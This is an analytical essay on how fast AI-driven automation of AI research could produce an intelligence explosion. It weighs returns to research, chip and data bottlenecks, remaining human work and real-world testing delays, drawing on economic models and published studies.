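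They estimated that the improvements an agent could reach in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work. Agents have since become much stronger. At the time, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI had solved about fifty of the open problems on a list left by Paul Erdős, with about six hundred remaining. By the autumn, OpenAI's agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The evidence that agents find only shallow improvements is therefore somewhat out of date, though the model does predict such successive jumps.

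The search for improvements can also become self-sustaining. Cunningham and Shetty measure an AI's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon lets the AI find enough improvements to more than double the next model's time horizon. That depends on how many discoveries remain just beyond the AI's current ability, which nobody knows.

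### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit when AI speeds up work on only some components of a system. Suppose that two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process infinitely efficient, training would still need half the original compute, so its efficiency would only double. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process too.

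Some components also have limited room to improve. If the programs that carry out a chip's calculations use 50% of its capacity, they can at most become twice as fast. A take-off of ten doublings needs a thousandfold improvement, so most of it must come from methods that are far from their limits. Some algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. But AI is likely to help most where people can check results easily, and those may not be the components with the most room to improve.

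This makes early signs of a take-off hard to interpret. If the pace of AI research suddenly doubled for three months, developers might be seeing the start of a take-off or the last easy gains in one component. To tell which, they would have to look at which parts of their software were improving and how much more those parts could improve.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In September, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam combined many of these arguments in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, that it is helping to improve itself, and that progress will be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

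He first argues that real research is harder for AI than tests suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than one would expect from their scores on coding tests. He also argues that a huge increase in AI activity produces only a small increase in useful work. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) restates this finding with figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Each doubling of tokens thus went with about 7% more experiments.

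That figure may be misleading. Chips limit the number of experiments whatever the AI does, but AI could be helping researchers choose better ones. The AI Futures Project expects most of the benefit to come from these better choices, and a count of experiments wouldn't measure that.

Naam's third argument is that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its rate of progress, which suggests that AI is partly making up for the problems getting harder. This is decent evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because steady progress takes growing effort at any value of r.

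He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, but others read the evidence differently. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress was getting more expensive. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data, some of which are not public, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of an acceleration there.

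Naam's October essay considers whether vast numbers of AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. He argues that more agents solve many problems faster but add much less ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains may level off altogether. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that loss and repetition will grow as developers use more agents and compute. This is a serious objection to forecasting models in which doubling the number of AI copies nearly doubles research effort. It is a weaker objection to an explosion driven by better AI models, and Naam admits that there is little experimental data on large groups of agents. The OpenAI agents that solved the Millennium Prize problem reportedly numbered about 10,000, which at least shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem.

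The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, makes nearly the opposite case. In an essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and both let an AI practise and check its answers. But a new training method takes much longer to check than a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also agrees with sceptics that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

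Naam's figure of five to ten is the least certain part of his case. In his chart of the feedback's strength, he credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own inputs gave a result much closer to the threshold. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and found that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimated that each point had added 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the effect would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. They also thought the effect had been growing.

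Both calculations describe AI that still does only part of the research. Naam is right that automating the rest won't end diminishing returns, but it could strengthen the feedback considerably, since people would no longer have to do the remaining work. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

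Without those data, r could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and chips don't limit the AI. If r is about 0.8, ten doublings take 17 months and twenty take more than five years. If r is 2, ten doublings take five months, and twenty still take only about five months.

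## Would scarce chips or remaining human work slow it down?

AIs doing research would need chips to test their ideas, and at first they would probably also need people for the parts they still did badly. A shortage of either could hold back a take-off even if r, the returns to research, were well above 1. If a developer suddenly had a thousand times as much AI labour but no more chips, its research might go hundreds of times faster or only twice as fast.

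### How well thinking can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

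The standard formula for combining the two is

R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, as in the growth equation. K is the compute available for research, L is labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies labour by a thousand while the chips stay the same. At σ = 0.5 the inner exponent is −1, so research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. At σ = 1 it rises to the square root of 1,000, about 32. At σ = 2 it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², about 266.

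| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, adding labour without adding chips can raise research effort only up to a limit. Duplicated work also means that progress speeds up by less than effort rises. If the pace of progress scales with effort to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress about eight times as fast.

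In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when progress on fixed chips would keep accelerating. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate forever only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. If they did, a human team of constant size could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

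Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that AI companies spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute. In a competitive market that share should equal γ, so they used two-thirds. In this middle case, r would have to exceed 3, and all their estimates of r are lower.

Scarce chips can make a take-off much longer. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, r is 2 and λ is 0.6, ten doublings take about five months when chips don't matter. They take 14 months with σ = 1 and a weight of two-thirds on compute. If r is 0.8 instead, the same change lengthens the ten doublings from 17 months to about eight years.

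### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI developers. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, so it should be possible to estimate σ from how the companies responded.

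In the basic version of the analysis, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is therefore 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, a thousandfold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 330.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just compute. The number of such experiments is a company's research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the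 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. At 0.89, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies effort by about 16. The companies may also have bought more compute because larger models worked better, rather than because compute was cheap.

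Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for a bottleneck in compute, experiments or data was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, though the evidence doesn't rule out a bottleneck.

### Gains that came with larger training runs

Chips could also limit progress if better algorithms pay off mainly in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the sources of gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed later refinements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more training compute each weakened model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the refinements saved less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together,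 including the move to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the main earlier design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

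These two changes account for about ten of the nearly 12 doublings of efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. In a very small training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, all the innovations together might have given only a 20-fold gain, or about four doublings. Much of the apparent decade of steady discovery may therefore have been a few discoveries whose value grew as developers bought more chips.

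If that is right, progress with a fixed number of chips would lose one of its main sources. But efficiency could still improve. A developer that discovered a design comparable to the transformer today would immediately get the full gain it offers for a training run of today's size. Progress would come in jumps, and the length of a take-off would depend on how many such designs remained and how quickly AI could recognise them.

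Such ideas might be hard to recognise, because they can look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some might even make small models worse. But their own experiments are mildly encouraging. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible, although their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

The extrapolation from those models to the runs of 2023 covers several orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which developers have relied on much more since 2023.

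### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion sometimes use values of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If these are applied directly to the pace of software progress, with equal weights, the maximum is between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

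Forethought thinks the lower ceilings are implausible because AI researchers could save compute in many ways, such as by running smaller and shorter tests. A washing-machine factory, by contrast, can't learn much by building tiny washing machines. Researchers could also improve every part of the software.

They could also choose better experiments. Economic estimates of σ, like estimates of r based on headcount, leave out the effect of cleverer workers. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but research probably rewards ability more than factory work does. The estimates of σ also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a take-off might change it by a factor of thousands.

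Another reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because they also make the frontier model more capable, so an experiment near the frontier still needs as much computing power as before.

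Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Algorithmic progress still did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence that progress could go a hundred times faster with a fixed supply of chips, since developers hired many more researchers and bought many more chips over the same period.

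There may also be ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, such as better software around a finished model. If even one of these could be enough for a take-off, a shortage of chips for other methods wouldn't matter. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. Human firms take years to do that, but Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

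Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that chips would probably not hold back a take-off until its later stages. This may understate the limit from chips a little. By Forethought's own formula, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress about ten times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1, a difference that greatly affects estimates of a take-off's length. Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude (about 17 doublings) within a year on unchanged hardware.

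The formula also doesn't show a choice that developers already face, which is how to divide a limited budget of chips between AI researchers and their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been tiny at the start, but it can't grow that fast for long without taking chips away from experiments.

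### Measuring σ directly

Ho and Whitfill think we have already learned most of what we can from statistical analysis of messy historical data. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, chips would be less of an obstacle than sceptics think. Researchers could also test systematically whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

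Both experiments have limits. Only a few companies can afford to test an idea at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues say that randomising the amount of labour as well would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of some staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, the managers' answers might be weak evidence about a take-off. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.41 at σ = 1 and 1.46 at σ = 2, and few managers could distinguish between these results. The differences become obvious only when labour grows by orders of magnitude. Experiments with AI agents therefore look much more promising, because a developer can run ten or ten thousand agents on the same problem, which it can't do with employees.

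Such an experiment could also show how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models wrongly assume progress can become arbitrarily fast as the number of researchers grows. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Likewise, more chips allow more AI experiments to run at once, but don't shorten the sequence of calculations within each one.

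AIs doing research would be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with everything existing copies know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly developers find better ways to divide up research and combine the results. If those methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which outcome is likely.

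### The work that people still do

Like scarce chips, remaining human work can limit a take-off. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold, unless the developer reorganises the work so that it needs less from people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models such reorganisation. AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share α (alpha) of them. The developer moves its staff to the remaining tasks, and here σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. With unlimited AI labour, research output can rise by at most a factor of

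1 / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, the developer needs every task in fixed proportions. If only a tenth of the tasks are left to people, they can do ten times as much of each, so output can rise at most tenfold. At higher values of σ, extra automated work can partly make up for scarce human work, so this limit rises steeply.

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.61 |
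|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for σ, which comes from *GATE* rather than from data on AI research. AI labour would also be limited in practice. If it were a thousand times the human workforce and people still did a tenth of the tasks, output would rise about 93-fold at σ = 0.5.

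In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over more tasks and to do each task with less compute. If AI becomes more efficient but takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks still done by humans eventually limit overall progress. Taking over new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips across more work, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the share left to people from time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete half the time. Since 2023, frontier models' time horizon on METR's tests has doubled every 131 days. Based on the distribution of METR's task lengths, each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. At that pace, the human share would fall from 10% to 1% in about 11 months. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software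 and the rest to more compute, so with a fixed supply of chips the same fall would take about two years, before counting any acceleration.

Tadepalli calculated a return for each of the two requirements, with 1 as the threshold for an explosion. The return was 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, AI took over tasks fast enough in 85%, became efficient fast enough in 56%, and did both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

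So leftover human work looks less likely to prevent an explosion than slow gains in efficiency do. But this result depends on long tasks being the hard ones. Some short tasks might stay with people for other reasons, for example because they require judgement about what is worth building. One reason for caution is Naam's evidence that OpenAI's models needed help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores would suggest. On the other hand, the model may understate the chance of an explosion, because in it AI never takes over the last human tasks, and an AI with better judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient one.

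Tadepalli stresses that the model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The 49% is therefore the estimated chance that AI labour could sustain an explosion if chips for experiments were no obstacle, and any shortage of them would lower it.

### When the supply of chips grows too

The supply of chips is fixed only over short periods. AI could help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers for the same money and electricity. It could also help build more chips by running factories and the robots inside them. Both are feedback loops, like AI improving AI software, but they include physical steps.

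Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order makes sense because a developer needs new ideas to improve its software but not to build another copy of an existing factory.

Better algorithms can take effect sooner than new chips, and new chips sooner than new factories. A developer can use a better algorithm within hours of finding it, or after the next training run. A finished chip design takes months to manufacture before anyone can install the chips, and a new factory for advanced chips usually takes years to build and equip. AI might shorten these delays a good deal, especially if robots did the building, but it would need the robots first. A take-off that had to wait for new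 factories would be too slow to count as hard.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can still do so together. Cunningham and colleagues show this with three loops. One runs through better algorithms, another through income from AI that pays for training compute and data, and the third through income that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. Under their assumptions, progress accelerates if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1. For example, loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough together because they total 1.1, though none would be enough alone.

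Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, developed the general theory behind this condition. Their theory includes improvements that spread from one field of research to another, and economic growth that pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years after AI fully automated software research and took over just 5% of the work in other sectors. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result if AI took over further tasks fast enough.

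As in the simpler equations, some other limit would have to take over before then. Even so, the result suggests that if a software intelligence explosion fizzled out for lack of chips, progress might speed up again a few years later as chips became better and more plentiful. A developer could then have two bursts of progress with a slow period between them, and people might disagree about whether to count them as one take-off.

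The economic loop is already running inside AI companies, because better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the total computing capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

At 3.3-fold a year, computing capacity grows by about 2% in a week, 35% in three months and 230% in a year. New chips would therefore have almost no effect on a take-off lasting days and little effect on one lasting three months, but they would help considerably over a year. At σ = 0.5, for example, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort at the start of the year. That limit rises in proportion to compute, so by the end of the year it would be 6.6 times the original effort.

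Capacity probably can't keep growing that fast for many years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit the expansion. Growing 3.3-fold a year for five years would multiply capacity by about 390. Unless chips became cheaper and more efficient at nearly the same rate, spending and electricity use would have to rise by orders of magnitude. Faster economic growth from AI could pay for some of this, but power stations would still take time to build.

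These limits matter most for take-offs that last several years. In a take-off of a few months, the developer would have to rely mostly on chips already installed or on order when it began. A shortage of power or money in the years beforehand could still leave the developer with fewer chips to start with.

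## Would data and real-world testing slow it down?

AI models learn from data, so an AI that designs its successor also needs data to train it. Some of that data is already on the internet, and computers can generate more. But nobody knows whether a drug works until patients have taken it, or whether a business plan works until a company has tried it. If AI needs results like these to keep improving, a take-off would have to wait for them, however quickly the AI thinks.

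### Better algorithms or better data

"Algorithmic efficiency" is a slightly misleading name, as Epoch AI admits, because better training data raises it too. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that data accounts for a large part of the gains. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which is far better despite having nearly the same design. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks developers use to test their models.

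Developers have also spent billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from doctors, scientists and other experts, and on copies of popular websites where AI agents can practise. Millidge took this as a reason to expect general AI slightly later. If models need experts to teach them each skill, they probably lack a general ability to learn, and teaching them every skill this way would be slow and expensive.

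An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its formula, fitted to 231 language models, gave the eight-month doubling time for training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The formula measures better use of data and better use of a model's parameters separately. Between a 2012 design and OpenAI's GPT-3, better use of data accounted for 16.8% of the improvement and better use of parameters for 2.1%. Larger models and larger datasets accounted for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think data won't hold AI back, because algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of text.

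But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't distinguish between an algorithm that learns more from each page and a dataset with better pages. Their result is therefore compatible with Millidge's view, and gives little reason to dismiss concerns about a shortage of good data.

Millidge suggested settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data. An experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, did roughly that, using a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the two separate gains.

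By these figures, efficiency would have doubled about half as often without better data. If a take-off lost the same share of its progress, its first doubling would take about twice as long, and the whole take-off would too if the doubling ratio stayed the same.

The experiment probably overstates the importance of data at the frontier. It used about a millionth of the compute of a leading training run in 2024, and small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less capacity for anything else. Many improvements in model design also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, and small runs can't measure that benefit.

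The length of a take-off depends more on whether AI could do the data work itself. Filtering data suits automated researchers well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that they could train models on different selections of data and keep whichever worked best, which takes chips but no new information from the outside world. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages, and discarding parts of a fixed archive can only improve it so much. Better filtering could therefore contribute to a short burst of progress, but not an indefinite one.

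### Data that AI makes for itself

Developers already train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have written. They also build practice tasks, in which a model tries to do something, a program marks the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could automate much of this work. They regard filtering web text as a one-time gain, but note that developers have only begun to learn how to build good practice tasks.

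Correcting a model's failures currently takes a lot of human work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer spends about a week building a practice task to correct one observed failure in a leading model. Ten thousand AI agents working at that pace could build ten thousand such tasks a week, but the tasks would help only if the program that marks them could reliably detect success.

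The reliability of an automatic check matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and gets half of them right. The check accepts all 500 right answers, but also 5% of the wrong ones, which is 25. About 95% of the accepted answers are right, so they make good training data. On much harder problems, the model gets only 10 of 1,000 right. The same check accepts those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. A model trained on them would mostly learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

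A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line accepts practically no wrong ones, so this method can keep working as the problems get harder. Automatic checks of software are less reliable than they look. According to Reed, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes faults in real programs. The problem can be much worse in other fields. *Lab vs. Life* describes a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

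Reed thinks that for most jobs the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet contains plenty of advice about running a company or negotiating a treaty, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing so. Training on that advice is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the finished work. Better algorithms might let a model learn from a thousandth as many examples, but it would still need some.

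This is somewhat overstated, since companies have years of emails, accounts and meeting notes, and AI developers could buy some of them. But companies keep much of their most valuable knowledge secret, and employees never write down a lot of what they know.

Reed also doubts that simulations could replace real-world data. A simulated market can contain only the preferences its designer knows about, whereas real customers reveal theirs by choosing between real products. An AI could become excellent at selling to simulated customers and still fail with real ones. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", in which the AI's scores would shoot up while its usefulness outside the laboratory hardly changed. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

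One reply is that people also start new jobs without complete data and learn as they go, and an AI could do the same if researchers found a good enough learning method. Reed answers that researchers would need to try the methods on a wide range of real problems to tell which was best. This seems too pessimistic, because developers could keep some programming languages, games and branches of mathematics out of a model's training and then measure how quickly it learned them. Such tests wouldn't prove that the AI could learn to run a hospital, but they would help researchers choose between methods. The AI would still need some time in the hospital to learn the job, though perhaps much less than a person would.

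### How long a result takes

AI can learn from its attempts only as fast as it finds out which ones worked. The time this takes differs enormously between, for example, checking a mathematical proof, running a drug trial and testing a company's strategy.

| Task | Time to a verdict | What mostly sets the time | Verdicts within a three-month take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by a computer | Often seconds, longer for very long proofs | Computing | Thousands or more |
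| Drug trial | Usually years | The disease, recruitment and safety rules | Almost none |
| Company strategy | Months to years | Customers, staff and competitors | Early signs at best |

In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey accepts that people who expect a fast take-off are probably right about mathematics and computer science, where checking is almost instant. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly reports that AI companies already use agents productively to make their systems faster and more efficient, because it is easy to check whether a change works.

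Where checking is this quick, a developer could also gain a great deal by running many agents at once. If 10,000 agents worked on a mathematical problem for four days, together they would put in more than a hundred years of work. They would duplicate some of it, but each could quickly test an idea and move on to the next.

Running more agents helps much less with a drug trial. Finding out whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years. AI could propose better drugs, recruit patients faster and find early signs in the blood that predict the final result. But researchers would first have to confirm that those signs predict it, which might take another long trial.

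A company's strategy is slow and difficult to judge. An online shop can test a new price in days, but an expansion into another country may take years to become profitable. Even then, nobody can rerun those years with a different strategy, so the managers may not know whether they chose well or got lucky. An AI that advised a thousand companies would learn much more each quarter because it would see a thousand results, but it would still have to wait another quarter to test those lessons.

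Self-driving cars show how these delays can add up. *Lab vs. Life* traces the development of Waymo's cars back about 20 years and attributes its length to the careful trials each stage needed on real roads. Some faults appeared only in use, such as when idle Waymo cars in one car park kept honking at one another in the middle of the night. By contrast, programs that learn board games from perfect feedback have passed the best human players within hours or days.

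AI research depends on real-world testing more than mathematics does but less than medicine, because its experiments run in data centres and its delays come mostly from chips. A shortage of real-world data could therefore slow progress in many other fields while barely affecting AI research.

### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities affect how fast AI research goes. An AI that kept getting better at designing training methods could therefore speed up its own improvement without getting much better at medicine or management.

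Broad abilities also accelerate only if they gain enough from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. With the invented numbers in the next table, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, but the gain in broad ability halves each time because the data that would improve it is running out.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Gain in broad ability (points) | Points gained per month |
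|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 0.64 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 1 | 2 |

Efficiency would grow explosively while progress in broad ability faded. Broad ability would accelerate too only if its gain per doubling shrank by less than 20% each time. So the length of this take-off depends heavily on which measure is used, and an AI that had raced ahead in AI research might still be far from beating people at virtually every cognitive task.

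Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover other easily checked work, including mathematics, much of programming and perhaps parts of computational chemistry. It might also become a broad acceleration. An AI trying only to improve its test scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples while in use, which would make it much better at picking up other jobs.

The opposite could also happen if AI research turns out to require broad abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both of the agents' versions.

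The agents' mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. When they reviewed their own work, they identified many of the problems that the experts later found, but they added caveats instead of changing direction.

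The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew which versions AI had written and may have preferred their own approach. The results also depend on the software that managed the agents' time and reviews, which developers might improve quickly. Still, the results give reason to doubt that skill at easily checked tasks automatically brings the judgement that open-ended research needs. If it doesn't, a narrow acceleration would slow down once the easily checked improvements to AI ran out.

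### Human institutions and a take-off in the laboratory

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to test for it regularly, though they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

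They ask whether these delays could be shortened if AI designs promising drugs faster than anyone can test them, either by replacing some of the testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. This is a sensible question because, although biology accounts for some of the years a drug spends in trials, others come from procedures that people could change.

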